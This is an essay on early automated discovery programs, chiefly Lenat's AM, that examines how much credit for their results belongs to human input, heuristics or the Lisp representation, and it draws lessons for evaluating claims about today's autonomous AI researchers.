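# What early automated discovery programs teach about evaluating autonomous AI researchers

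## What were the early discovery programs, and what is claimed for their successors?

Automated discovery is the attempt to make computer programs find new concepts, laws or hypotheses. The work began at Stanford University in the mid-1960s with a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Over the next two decades, researchers there and at Carnegie Mellon University built discovery programs for mathematics, physics and the design of war-game fleets. Critics who re-examined the programs later argued that people had supplied much of the guidance, data or notation behind the successes. Their arguments have become useful again because companies and universities now claim that far stronger systems do research by themselves.

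### Discovery as search

Most of the early programs rest on the idea that discovery is a form of ordinary problem solving. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, argued with Langley and Bradshaw in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (1981) that discovery needs no special theory, because its component steps are the same as those of other problem solving. The crudest method they describe is generate-and-test, in which one process produces candidate solutions and another checks each of them. Heuristic search improves on this by making new candidates out of old ones, so that earlier results can guide the next attempt.

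Douglas Lenat, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote two of the best-known early discovery programs, used a number puzzle to illustrate the parts of such a program. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) asked what comes next in the sequence 1, 1, 8, 1, 27, 1, 64, 1, 125, 1. One permitted step is to split the sequence into alternate terms, which leaves a row of ones and the row 1, 8, 27, 64, 125. Another is to take the differences between neighbours, which for the second row gives 7, 19, 37, 61, then 12, 18, 24, then 6, 6. The search ends at a constant row, and working back up from it (24 + 6 = 30, 61 + 30 = 91, 125 + 91 = 216) gives the next term. Strictly, any number could follow, and 216 is the expected answer only because people prefer simple rules.

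The suggestion to try splitting is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for choosing what to try next or judging a result. The check for a constant row is the evaluator, the test or score that separates good candidates from bad ones. The representation is the form that a program's concepts or data take, and it determines what small changes to them can produce. If the same terms were spelled out as words, the differencing step would have nothing to subtract. The representation and the permitted steps together determine the search space, the set of all candidates the program could produce. Splitting and differencing work on many sequences but not on the powers of two. The differences of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 are 1, 2, 4, 8, so a program with only those steps and a test for constant rows would keep subtracting forever. Lenat gave the example of a program that experiments inside a simulation of Newton's physics,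 which can rediscover Newton's mechanics, perhaps in a new formulation, but cannot discover anything beyond it.

Search spaces are usually too big to search exhaustively. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of Lenat's programs, explains why. Combining a small stock of concepts once gives a manageable number of new definitions, but to get past the trivial ones, a program has to combine its results again, and the number then grows very quickly. With 115 starting concepts and a single operation that joins two of them, the first round has 115 × 115 = 13,225 candidates, and the second, working on those alone, has about 175 million.

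Heuristics can make a large search space manageable in two ways. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) describes the Stanford chemistry program of that name, which starts from a procedure that lists every possible arrangement of a given set of atoms exactly once, then uses chemical knowledge to strike out the implausible ones. Lenat's mathematics program AM has no such list. Its heuristics propose the candidates, as his doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), explains. Removing a heuristic therefore widens DENDRAL's search space but shrinks AM's. This matters for credit because whoever wrote AM's heuristics also set the limits of what AM could find.

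### From DENDRAL to Adam

DENDRAL's task came partly from space research. In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum was looking for a scientific problem he could use to study how people form hypotheses from data. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the charged fragments produced when an instrument breaks the molecule apart. Lederberg was involved in a NASA mission to Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds there that no one had catalogued on Earth.

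The program's rules about how molecules break came from long consultations with specialists, so the group also set out to build a program that would infer such rules from examples. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) described the plan, which became Meta-DENDRAL. *Applications-oriented AI Research* (Bennett, Buchanan and colleagues, 1979), a section of an AI handbook, summarized the results of both programs.

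Lenat followed his thesis on AM with a conference paper, *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977). AM eventually stalled, and Lenat came to think this was because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. A successor conceived in 1976 was meant to look for heuristics as well as concepts, and *EURISKO* (1983) reports on six years of work on it. At Carnegie Mellon, Patrick Langley wrote a program that looks for laws in data. *BACON* (1977) presents the original version, and *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (1979) presents a more capable one. Adam, a robot that runs its own laboratory experiments on yeast, came a generation later. Ross King's group introduced it in *The Automation of Science* (2009).

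| Program | Date | Task | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | from 1965 | Infer a molecule's structure, at first from its mass spectrum | Equalled experts in some very specialised areas, according to Bennett and colleagues |
| Meta-DENDRAL | by 1971 | Infer the rules by which molecules break up in the instrument | Found new rules for three related families of molecules, according to Bennett and colleagues |
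| AM | 1976 | Develop concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics | Rediscovered hundreds of known concepts and theorems in one hour, according to Lenat |
| EURISKO | from 1976 | Learn new heuristics and concepts in eight domains, from number theory to naval fleet design | Found some "very powerful new concepts, designs, and heuristics", according to Lenat |
| BACON | from 1977 | Find laws in numerical data | Rediscovered versions of Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and others, according to Langley |
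| Adam | 2009 | Propose and test hypotheses about yeast genes | Did both autonomously, and manual experiments confirmed its conclusions, according to *The Automation of Science* |

AM and BACON mostly rediscovered things people already knew. Rediscovery is a convenient test because the program's result can be compared with the right answer, but the person who sets up the test also knows that answer. In the original BACON, the data came from an artificial two-dimensional universe. The programmer chose both the attributes the program could observe, such as position, colour and velocity, and the laws that governed them. The program succeeded when it constructed a quantity that stayed constant and used every attribute in the programmer's law. Langley was open about this, and listed as a limitation the program's built-in knowledge that time and objects are useful to generalise over.

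The programs also differ in how much subject knowledge their makers put in. Simon and colleagues were proud that BACON and AM relied on weak methods, their term for general techniques that need little prior knowledge of a field. Lindsay and colleagues, who built DENDRAL, instead concluded from its success that specific knowledge is the main source of intelligence, in machines and in people, and that a simple method of inference is sufficient once a program has enough of that knowledge. If they are right, a program that performs like a chemist may do so mostly because of what its makers learned from chemists.

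Haase recalled that AM seemed at the time to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. EURISKO owes much of its later fame to a fleet-design game. According to Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Lenat took the program to a competition and it won. They write that it won again the next year, after the organisers changed the rules a week before the contest.

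### What a current AI researcher is

A current AI researcher, or AI scientist, is one language model, or many working together, with tools for searching the literature, running code and sometimes operating laboratory equipment. It proposes ideas, runs experiments or proves theorems, and writes up the result. As of late 2026, such systems have settled famous open problems, including some that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Machines can therefore make discoveries, but what a particular announcement establishes has to be worked out case by case.

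The newer systems can still be described as search. The model generates candidates, and an experiment, a numerical score or a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof) evaluates them. The big change is that an outsider can inspect much less. Lenat could list AM's 115 starting concepts and print its 242 heuristics in an appendix, so a sceptical reader could ask what each had contributed. A language model starts from a large share of what people have published, and its heuristics, if that is still the right word, lie in billions of numerical settings that nobody can read as rules. Its search space is vast, since it can write any text or program. That removes much of what held the early programs back, but it also makes it harder to find out who or what supplied the decisive idea.

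### Five claims in one announcement

Lenat wrote that AM "discovered" natural numbers, multiplication, factors and primes, and defined the word in a footnote. It meant that the program had picked out the concept as a distinct entity, for instance by formulating a definition, and had rated it worth investigating. Most people hear a good deal more than that in the word. When a laboratory announces that its AI system has made a discovery, it may be making any or all of these claims:

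1. The result is correct.
2. The result is new.
3. The result matters.
4. The system reached it without human input.
5. The system can do it again on other problems.

Correctness is often the easiest question to settle. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, but somebody has to check a claim about yeast with further lab experiments, as King's group did with Adam's conclusions. Lenat did not design AM to prove anything, so it produced conjectures with no assurance that they were correct. One was that every whole number above one breaks down into primes in only one way, which mathematicians already knew from proofs made independently of AM.

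When Lenat called a concept new, he typically meant new to AM, though several were also new to him. He acknowledged in his thesis that AM found no "new-to-Mankind" mathematics purely on its own, though it inspired a couple of small results. Meta-DENDRAL has a better record, because nobody had previously reported rules for its three families of molecules. Novelty is harder to check with a language model, because its training text may have included the answer or something close to it, a problem researchers call contamination.

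Whether a result matters is a judgement that people can often make only later. AM gave each of its concepts a numerical worth, but Lenat conceded that only hindsight shows which of them are worthwhile. DENDRAL equalled experts on some problems, and chemists outside the project used it in their own research. But after more than fifteen years of development, its makers concluded that its impact on the conduct of organic chemistry had been "quite limited".

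Human input is harder to define. It includes anything people contribute to a result, such as the problem, the data, hints, corrections, names, and even the choice of which output to report. Taken literally, "without human input" is false of every program, since somebody built it and decided to run it. To be worth testing, a claim must specify which contributions were absent, and from what point on. King's group could fairly report that Adam generated and tested its hypotheses autonomously. The University of Cambridge's announcement credited two of its scientists with helping to build the model of yeast metabolism that served as Adam's background knowledge. The same two designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. Both accounts can be true, because Adam's autonomy began after the model and the experimental format were in place.

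The remaining claim is that the system can repeat its success. One success is weak evidence for this, particularly if its makers report selectively, showing their best runs without saying how many others there were. Langley offered breadth as evidence. Using the same few heuristics, BACON.3 also found versions of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration. Lenat tried AM in a new field by adding a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, and by his account it was almost as productive there as in its original field. Within a single long run, however, AM's performance got worse the further it moved from the concepts Lenat had given it, and it had difficulty forming heuristics that suited the new ones it created.

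## What did AM discover, and what did its author supply?

AM is useful for studying human input because its author published a numbered, task-by-task account of a run and marked many of the points where a person intervened. Some of these entries are hard to reconcile with what he wrote about the same run a few pages later.

### How the program worked

Lenat chose AM's 115 starting concepts to resemble those a child of about four might have. They included sets, lists and bags (sets in which the same item can appear more than once), but not the concept of number. Others were operations, such as joining two structures or deleting an item, and some of these made new operations out of old ones. Composing runs one operation after another, inverting works backwards from a result to what could have produced it, and coalescing gives an operation the same input twice, which turns multiplication into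 squaring.

AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, algorithms and so on. Most slots began empty. AM worked only by filling in slots and checking the entries, using about 250 heuristics that Lenat supplied as if-then rules. One rule was to look for a more general version of a concept if AM found very few examples of it. A rule could add an entry to a slot, create a new concept or suggest a task for later. Lenat described these rules as sophisticated and "adult", in contrast to the childlike concepts they worked on.

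Suggested tasks went onto an agenda, a list in order of priority, and AM always took the task at the top. Every suggestion came with at least one reason, which consisted of an English phrase and a rating from 0 to 1,000. AM could not interpret the phrases, only check whether two of them were identical. It combined the ratings with three numbers that Lenat called Worths, one for the kind of action, one for the slot and one for the concept:

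priority = √(sum of the squared ratings) ÷ 1,000 × (0.2 × action + 0.3 × slot + 0.5 × concept)

The first part could not exceed 1. Lenat's example is the task of checking examples of primes, with four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the summed squares is about 648, which becomes 0.648. With Worths of 100 for checking, 700 for the examples slot and 800 for primes, the bracket is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. Multiplying the two parts gives a priority of about 408. The priority also set the task's budget, here about 41 seconds of processor time and 204 units of memory.

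Lenat set all the initial Worths by hand, and AM then raised or lowered its concepts' Worths as it ran. He called the formula an ad hoc guess and left it alone because it worked. AM had no goal to reach, so a run ended when memory was full.

### From multiplication to Goldbach's conjecture

The published run has 256 numbered tasks. By task 44, AM had produced a stand-in for the natural numbers by loosening its test for whether two lists are equal. Each number was a bag of identical marks, so three was (T T T). At task 57, AM produced multiplication, as an operation that copies one bag once for every item in another and combines the copies. Three copies of (T T), for example, make a bag of six marks. AM reached the same operation in two other ways. Under its rules, such coincidences were a sign of importance, and the Worth of multiplication rose far above that of any other concept.

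At task 90 AM inverted multiplication. The new operation takes a number and lists every bag of numbers greater than one whose product is that number. For 12, the bags are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). At task 144 AM merged all the bags for a number into a single set, which gives the number's divisors. It then grouped numbers by how many divisors they have. It found no numbers with zero divisors, and only the number 1 had exactly one. It found about 19 numbers with two divisors in roughly 170 attempts, a proportion that its rules rated as promising.

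At task 153, AM checked its examples of numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes, and found no pattern. Lenat described the moment as heart-stopping because the program seemed about to drop them. AM kept them because of a pattern in the numbers with three divisors. Every example it had found was a perfect square whose square root had two divisors. AM raised the Worth of every concept involved, and three tasks later it conjectured that a number has two divisors exactly when its square has three.

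This account is inconsistent about whether 1 counts as a divisor. If no bag may contain 1, then merging the bags for 13 gives a set containing only 13, so a prime has one divisor instead of two. The later results require 1 to count as a divisor, but Lenat's trace does not explain how it came to be included. Lenat may have described the merging loosely, or the 1 may have come from an algorithm for divisors that a person gave AM at task 146, three tasks before AM began counting divisors.

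After a long detour through squares of squares, AM returned to the inverse of multiplication at task 177. Every number it examined had a bag of factors that were all prime. AM narrowed the operation to such bags and found that each number had exactly one, such as (2 2 3) for 12. This is the unique factorisation theorem. In a longer excerpt elsewhere in Lenat's thesis, AM's evidence for it was about twenty examples.

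AM had also inverted addition to list all the ways of writing a number as a sum. This produced so many dull regularities that AM restricted the operation to smaller classes of numbers, including the even numbers. At task 194 it found that the sums for an even number always included one made up only of primes. Four tasks later it reached the result listed in the trace as Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

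### What the user gave AM during the run

A person, whom Lenat calls the user, watched AM work. These are the user's main contributions to the line of development just described, as Lenat recorded them.

| Task | What AM had | What the user supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | A relation between lists of equal length | The name "Same-size" |
| 44 | Bags of identical marks | The name "Numbers" |
| 57 | An operation that copies and pools bags | The name "TIMES" |
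| 137 | A slow method for square roots | A better algorithm |
| 142 | A slow method for inverse multiplication | A better algorithm |
| 144 | An operation that merges a number's bags | The name "Divisors" |
| 146 | A slow method for divisors | A better algorithm |
| 158 | The numbers with two divisors | The name "Primes" |
| 181 | One bag of primes for each number | The name "unique factorization theorem" |
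| 198 | Sums of primes for even numbers | The name "Goldbach's conjecture" |

Later in the same chapter, Lenat wrote that AM "received no help from the user" in its best run. *Results* (1976), a draft of the chapter in a computer file dated August of that year, has the same sentence and the same entries about algorithms and names, and Lenat kept them in the published thesis.

Lenat seems to have meant that the user did not steer AM in this run, although the user could have interrupted it and pushed it towards a particular task. Elsewhere in the thesis he calls his runs "totally unguided", which is closer to what the trace supports. He also points out that the user supplied an algorithm only when AM already had a slow way of doing the same thing. So the algorithm for square roots did not give AM the idea of a square root.

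Speed still mattered, because every task had a time limit and AM drew its conjectures from the examples it found in that time. Its own method had produced only about ten square roots. The user supplied the algorithm for divisors immediately before AM sorted numbers by their divisors, the step that isolated the primes. Without these algorithms, AM might have found the same patterns later, or it might have filled its memory first. None of Lenat's reported experiments on AM tested this. Judging by the trace, "no help" is false as written. It is fair to say that AM chose all its own tasks, but the user supplied three algorithms and more than twenty names.

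Lenat edited the output too. At task 46 he switched on a routine that printed AM's bags of marks as ordinary numerals. For the longer excerpt he touched up the wording, cut tasks that led nowhere, and rewrote AM's definition of numbers with two divisors to use the number 2. In that excerpt AM predicts that Goldbach's conjecture will be "cute but useless". When the user types "Why?", it replies that primes came from the study of divisors, which has little to do with addition. This apparent mathematical taste came from a heuristic that attached a ready-made note to any concept AM formed from the extreme cases of an operation, to the effect that conjectures linking the concept with that operation would be natural and useful. Lenat told his readers that AM's apparent command of English was an illusion, and he printed several pages of raw output for comparison.

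Lenat's larger contribution came before any run began. He acknowledged in a footnote that he might have unconsciously written heuristics that led to ideas he already knew. He tried to guard against this by refusing to add any rule that would help in only one situation. He also admitted that someone could probably write a reasonable-looking rule to produce any discovery AM missed. He estimated that he spent 500 hours writing the program, then 600 hours modifying, debugging and experimenting with it. Even if every rule he added during those 600 hours was general, he could see which additions led to familiar mathematics.

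Lenat proposed that a discovery escapes this problem only if neither the author nor the user knew of it beforehand. He counted two such discoveries, neither of which appears in the published run. The first was the idea of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM defined them and found a regularity in how they factorise, and Lenat then worked out a small theory of them by hand. He later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. The second was a use for Goldbach's conjecture in geometry. AM found that any angle up to 180 degrees can be matched to within one degree by adding two angles that each measure 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees. Lenat had thought both lines of work unpromising, which is good evidence that he did not steer AM towards them.

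### Why a name counts as human input

A program's author supplies its names as well as its algorithms, and those names can mislead. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about suggestive labels in programs in 1976, and Lenat repeated the point in his thesis. Calling a group of rules "Operation heuristics" does not make them relevant to every operation, though it gives that impression to a person reading the code.

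The warning applies equally to a program's results. AM's own label for multiplication was built from "Parallel-join2(Bags, Bags, Proj2)", and a reader has to work out what that expression does. A reader who sees the name "TIMES" instead will bring in everything they know about multiplication, including fractions and negative numbers, which AM never had.

The entry for task 198 shows how a famous name can imply more than the trace states. As the trace is worded, AM had found that every even number can be written as a sum of primes. That is trivially true, because any even number is a sum of 2s, as in 8 = 2 + 2 + 2 + 2. Goldbach's conjecture is much stronger, since it allows only two primes. Lenat may have left out the word "pair", since a footnote to task 201 refers to sums of two primes, and in the longer excerpt AM looks explicitly at pairs. Still, a reader who sees only Goldbach's name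 has no reason to check which statement AM reached.

Naming was also selective, because the user named the concepts he recognised. Nearly all of the twenty-odd names in the run belong to standard mathematics. Where the user had renamed a concept, Lenat printed only the new name in his diagram summarising the run, so the path through the diagram looks more like a mathematics course than it would have with AM's own labels.

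In at least one case, renaming a concept directly affected the program. Task 44, which produced the numbers, was on the agenda for six reasons, one of which was that the user had just renamed "Same-size". Under AM's formula, any additional reason raises a task's priority, up to a limit. Lenat did not print the ratings for this task, so there is no way to tell whether it would have reached the top as soon without the renaming. Another reason, a direct suggestion from a heuristic, may well have been enough.

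Lenat tested McDermott's objection in the plane geometry trial by adding concepts but no new heuristics. If the rules labelled as general had really been about sets, they should have been of little use there. AM produced the ideas of parallel lines and of similar and congruent triangles. It also kept returning to a relation between two triangles that share an angle and have parallel sides opposite it, which Lenat called "timberline" because he knew of no common name for it. He concluded that the generality was no illusion, but added in a footnote that it might be "a very good illusion". The trial is evidence that some of the rules were general, although it was a single trial and Lenat himself judged the results.

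### Lenat's own count

Lenat estimated that AM finished with 300 concepts, including the 115 it had started with. He counted about 25 of the new ones as winners, 100 as acceptable and 60 as losers. A typical run involved about 200 tasks, one hour of processor time and two hours of elapsed time.

By these figures, about one new concept in seven was a winner, and two in three were at least defensible. The losers were often very bad. AM investigated the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2. It built an operation that tests whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, true or false, into a third. At times it repeatedly composed the composition operation with itself. Lenat counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection". Few people who built such systems have been so frank, though Lenat also classified the concepts himself.

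Lenat selected the run he published, which he described as better than average and "perhaps the best overall run". He said it was carried out in two stages because of memory problems. In a note in the appendix, which contains the fuller version, he wrote that he had joined a couple of very good runs end to end, without rearranging them to AM's advantage. The 256 tasks may therefore not all come from one run. The selection did not favour AM in every respect, because it left out AM's few best discoveries, which came in other runs. The whole project used about 500 hours of processor time. Much of that must have gone into development, and Lenat did not give the number of complete runs alongside this figure.

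Lenat later reported somewhat larger results for AM than he had in his thesis. In *AM article for AI Handbook*, Lenat (1979) wrote that AM had defined about 300 new concepts, half of them (about 150) well known in mathematics. In the thesis, 300 was the final total, and about 185 of those concepts were new. He had described only about two dozen as significant, including the ones that mathematicians know well. He may have had other runs in mind by 1979, but the 1979 draft does not mention any.

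### Ritchie and Hanna's questions

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critique of how AI researchers report their work, using AM as their example. They had tried to work out from Lenat's thesis how the program ran, and found parts of the description unclear or inconsistent. Lenat saw the article well before publication and drafted a response in 1982. He strongly agreed with its moral but wished they had chosen someone else's program. He answered their detailed questions but did not address their general demand for better standards of reporting.

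Several of the questions concerned where AM kept its rules. According to the thesis, AM attached every rule to the concept and slot it dealt with, and found the relevant rules that way. Ritchie and Hanna could not see how that worked for the rules that suggested new tasks when the agenda had little of interest on it. Lenat, who had moved these rules several times as the program developed, replied that they had ended up in one long list, and that AM ran them all whenever the top priority fell below a certain level. The critics also argued that the rules for judging interest belonged with those for filling in a concept's Worth. Lenat agreed and wished he had thought of it. The critics had also noticed that some headings in his appendix of heuristics did not match the program's structure, and he confirmed that they had worked out the correct one. These replies settle the questions, but they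 also show that the critics were right about the thesis.

Another puzzle was that some of the printed rules applied only "after trying to" do something else, which is odd in a system of separate if-then rules because it depends on what other rules have already done. Lenat explained that AM ran the relevant rules in order and then ran them all a second time. It kept a detailed record of its work on the current task, so a rule could test whether the others had found anything. This explains how such a condition could work, and it means the order of the rules could affect the outcome.

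Lenat argued that his thesis could not have been too sloppy if the critics had guessed correctly on such points. They had recovered a good deal from the text, but they could not know their guesses were right until Lenat, who wrote the code, confirmed them.

Lenat's answers about the rules are less satisfying. The appendix lists the heuristics one by one, but he had written in the thesis that many were interwoven in the code. Ritchie and Hanna asked what this meant, and he replied that they had misunderstood. Three rules for finding examples, for instance, might work together as one fairly large piece of code, which he had then described as three separate rules. If each such piece counts as one rule, AM had about 150 rules instead of 243, and some were very big. The complications were in the rules, and the code that managed the agenda was as simple as he had reported.

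This corrects the count but doesn't resolve the difficulty. Lenat set out in his thesis to show that small, general rules can guide discovery. If some of the rules were large pieces of code, a one-sentence English summary could omit many of the decisions made inside them. Lenat had already conceded in the thesis that, because the rules were interwoven, he could not easily record what each one contributed to a result. A sceptic can therefore learn less from the printed list about what went into AM than it seems, and could learn the rest only from the code.

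Ritchie and Hanna also picked out several obscure steps, including some that Lenat had described only as "hacks". Lenat regretted the word and explained that these steps contained knowledge about how to write code in Interlisp, the version of the Lisp programming language that he used, and nothing specific to mathematics. His explanation directly answers any suspicion that he had hidden mathematical hints there, although it rests on his word. He also said that the steps were central to how and why AM worked. They allowed it to write and test tiny Lisp programs, which he called a fundamental source of its power. He referred readers to other papers for the details and accepted that he had not described the rules adequately.

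## Did AM's rules do the work, or the language it was written in?

Those tiny Lisp programs became the basis of a second explanation of AM's success. Lenat had credited the heuristics in his thesis, but *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983; longer journal version, 1984) gave much of the credit to how closely Lisp matches elementary mathematics. If the heuristics were mainly responsible, the same rules should do well in other fields, but if the match with Lisp was, they should fail wherever small changes to the code don't correspond to sensible changes in the subject.

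### The two explanations

In his thesis, Lenat made the case for the heuristics by taking known concepts and working backwards, looking for rules that could have led to them from something simpler. One rule is to study the inputs that give a function's most extreme results, if those results can be ordered. For example, if a function lists each number's divisors and the lists are ordered by length, the numbers with the shortest lists, apart from 1, are the primes. Another rule is to invert any interesting function, which leads from multiplication to divisors. Working back far enough reduces the discovery of primes to notions as basic as equality and substitution. Lenat built AM to apply such chains of rules forwards, starting from simple concepts.

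A chain like this shows that the rules can lead to a discovery, but not how many other paths they allow or how likely a program is to take the right one. Hindsight is also a problem, because Lenat suggested collecting rules by analysing many known discoveries.

The Lisp explanation starts with how AM stored a concept. Each definition was a short program that returned yes or no for a possible example. The definition of a set of sets, for instance, checked that the thing was a set and that every member was also a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it had a test for lists of lists. It would then treat the new test as the definition of a concept and might look for examples.

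By 1983, Lenat thought that AM had been searching among small Lisp programs, and only indirectly among mathematical concepts. Common mathematical functions are short in Lisp, so a program that makes small changes to short definitions will often produce another useful one. He wrote that this made it look "much more like a fluke that AM worked". He thanked John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and the logician Alonzo Church for the connection between the language and mathematics.

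This also gave Lenat a new explanation for why AM stalled. As AM combined its concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and fewer of its changes produced anything useful. Better heuristics might have helped, as the thesis had suggested, but Lenat now thought it more promising to bring in a human expert or to change the representation so that definitions became short again.

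In the abstract of their journal article, Lenat and Brown still called the heuristics AM's "source of power", and then argued that representation has a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories.

### From equality to numbers

AM's route to numbers began when it found very few pairs of equal structures, which set off its rule for generalising concepts with few examples. So a heuristic chose equality as the thing to change, but what AM could get by changing it depended on how the definition was written. In simplified form, the definition for two lists looks like this:

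```
equal(X, Y):
    if either list is empty:
        answer yes only if both are empty
    otherwise, answer yes only if:
        the first items of X and Y match, and
        equal(rest of X, rest of Y)
```

The definition applies itself to shorter and shorter lists. Given (A B) and (A C), it finds that the first items match and moves on to (B) and (C), which don't, so the answer is no. Now delete the line that compares the first items:

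```
same_size(X, Y):
    if either list is empty:
        answer yes only if both are empty
    otherwise, answer yes only if:
        same_size(rest of X, rest of Y)
```

This version of the definition tests only whether two lists have the same length, whatever they contain. It removes one item from each until a list runs out, and returns true if both run out together. So (A B) and (C D) pass, but (A B) and (A) fail.

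Even this small change takes some knowledge of programming, because the last line has to call the new definition. If it still called the old one, the result would be a test for lists that match everywhere except, perhaps, in the first position. Deleting the comparison of the remainders instead gives a test for lists that start with the same item. This is probably the "Equal-CARs" that *Results* lists beside "Same-size" and "some losers", since CAR is Lisp's name for the first item in a list. If Lenat had given AM equality as a single built-in operation, AM would have had no line to delete.

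AM then applied CANONIZE, one of its starting operations, to the strict test and the looser one. CANONIZE looks for a function f that puts things into a standard form, so that

same_size(X, Y) is true exactly when equal(f(X), f(Y)) is true.

To find f, AM altered the structures in a few simple ways and checked whether Same-size returned a different result. Reordering the items made no difference, so AM could use bags, which ignore order. The identity of the items made no difference either, so AM replaced every item with the mark T. Both (A B) and (C D) became (T T), and any two structures of the same size became equal. Lenat named these rows of identical marks "Numbers".

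AM already had addition in another form, as an operation for joining two bags. When AM restricted it to bags of T's, joining (T T) and (T T T) gave (T T T T T). The user renamed the operation "Add2". In the same way, removing one item from a bag became subtracting one, and finding the overlap of two bags became finding the smaller of two numbers. Taking a larger bag from a smaller one left nothing, which led AM to define "less than or equal to" as the relation that holds when subtracting the second number from the first leaves zero.

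None of this would have worked with sets, because a set ignores repetition. Joining {T} to {T} gives {T}, so one plus one would equal one. Lenat acknowledged in 1983 that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, since AM already had bags, which are the natural representation for arithmetic.

### Haase's analysis of CANONIZE

The step to numbers depended on CANONIZE, which Haase argued in 1987 was much less general than it sounded. By his account, AM used it only once and could hardly have used it again. CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of ways to group structures, all fixed in advance and based on simple changes such as reordering, adding, deleting or altering items. Once every item was a T, it had nothing left to work on. It also gave AM only one example of each size, such as (T T T), without the idea of the class of all structures with three items. Haase thought Lenat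 supplied the connection between the two when he chose the name "Numbers".

"Only once" is not quite right for every run. In one from June 1976, AM also applied CANONIZE to another loosened version of equality, shortly before it reached numbers. This produced a dozen examples, mostly empty structures and constants, which AM did not rate interesting enough to keep in full. The extra use doesn't affect Haase's main objection that CANONIZE could not build on its own results.

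The objection conflicts with Lenat's thesis, where he said he had refused to add rules that would help in only one situation. He described CANONIZE as applying to any pair of tests in which one is looser than the other, but if Haase is right, the code was useful for only one important discovery. Haase worked from published reports, conversations with Lenat and a partial reimplementation, so his account of AM's internals calls for some caution, but it is specific enough that someone with the code could check it.

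Haase accepted the Lisp explanation but thought it incomplete. In a 1986 memo, Haase estimated that AM's first definition of multiplication was only one small change away from its starting concepts, and that the operation that lists divisors was only five changes away. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both, but would not have singled them out from everything else it produced. Haase credited AM with turning the patterns it found into new concepts it could reuse. For example, AM could restrict addition to primes and arrive at Goldbach's conjecture because it had defined primes as a concept, rather than just recording that some numbers have two divisors.

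Haase's discovery program, CYRANO, grew out of this criticism. A prototype that stayed close to Lenat's designs duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. In the next version, Haase replaced CANONIZE with a procedure that builds the classes themselves, such as the class of all lists with five items. Operations on the lists carry over to the classes, so joining lists becomes addition. Because CYRANO treats the classes as ordinary concepts, the same procedure can in principle group them again. Haase expected this to lead to modular arithmetic, in which numbers count as the same if they leave the same remainder, but CYRANO had not got that far by 1987.

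### What Lenat's experiments tested

Lenat altered AM in several ways to see what its performance depended on. Some of these experiments were ablations, which remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. *Results* gives these outcomes:

| Change to AM | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Same starting Worth (200) for every concept | Same major discoveries in the same order, about three times slower |
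| Worth of 200 for every concept, old or new, throughout the run | About five times slower, with delays that grew over time |
| Random choice among the top 20 or so tasks | About three times slower per major discovery |
| Top task alternating with a random one | Rate of discovery fell by less than half |
| Random choice from the whole agenda, with no minimum priority and equal starting Worths | At least a couple of orders of magnitude slower |
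| Priority based only on the number of reasons for a task | AM never chose whole classes of tasks, such as checking examples |
| No concept of equality | AM never found equality or numbers |
| Cartesian product (all pairs from two sets) as an extra concept | AM found multiplication by a new route first, and spent longer on it |
| Plane geometry concepts, but no new heuristics | AM found several familiar geometric ideas |

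AM's run with equal starting Worths is good evidence that Lenat had not tuned those numbers to produce particular discoveries. AM wandered for long periods, especially at the start. Once it found a productive line of work, specific reasons from the heuristics outweighed the misleading Worths, and it carried on much as usual. Most of the Worths ended up close to their values in the original run.

Choosing randomly from the top 20 tasks did less damage than one might expect, partly because many of them were good. AM also gave low-priority tasks less time, so it soon finished with the bad ones. The average time AM allowed per task fell from 30 seconds to about 15. Lenat still found this version annoying to watch, because it would drop a topic halfway through and return to it a dozen tasks later.

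The fully random version is the best evidence in the table that Lisp alone doesn't explain AM's results. AM still had the same short definitions and the same ways of changing them, but the agenda grew to about 500 tasks and most of the new concepts were worthless. It is harder to tell how much the guidance contributed, because Lenat made three changes at once and the heuristics still proposed all the tasks.

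In another experiment, Lenat removed equality, one of AM's 115 starting concepts, but kept its heuristics and its Lisp. AM then spent its time on different kinds of lists and sets, and produced many boring results about them. Lenat called AM "minimally competent", meaning that removing any knowledge made it seem much less intelligent, while adding any made it seem slightly smarter. He expected less central concepts to matter less, but left readers to test this by removing them. Because both the heuristics and Lisp depended on a concept that Lenat had chosen, it is hard to give either one all the credit for AM's discovery of numbers.

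The geometry trial fits the heuristic explanation, because AM found new concepts there with its old rules. Lenat supplied definitions of points, lines, angles and triangles, and of equality for each of them, and specified what the new operations and tests applied to. The experiment took about two days. But the definitions were still Lisp programs, and loosening a test for equal triangles until it compares only their angles produces a test for similar triangles. Lenat did not report how AM reached similarity. If it did so this way, it used the same method that had produced "Same-size", and the geometry trial supports both explanations.

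Lenat warned that AM was too ad hoc for numerical results to mean much, and he left out the detailed figures for the first experiment because he thought they would mislead. The slowdowns are therefore rough estimates by the program's author, who also decided which discoveries counted as major.

### The missing ablation

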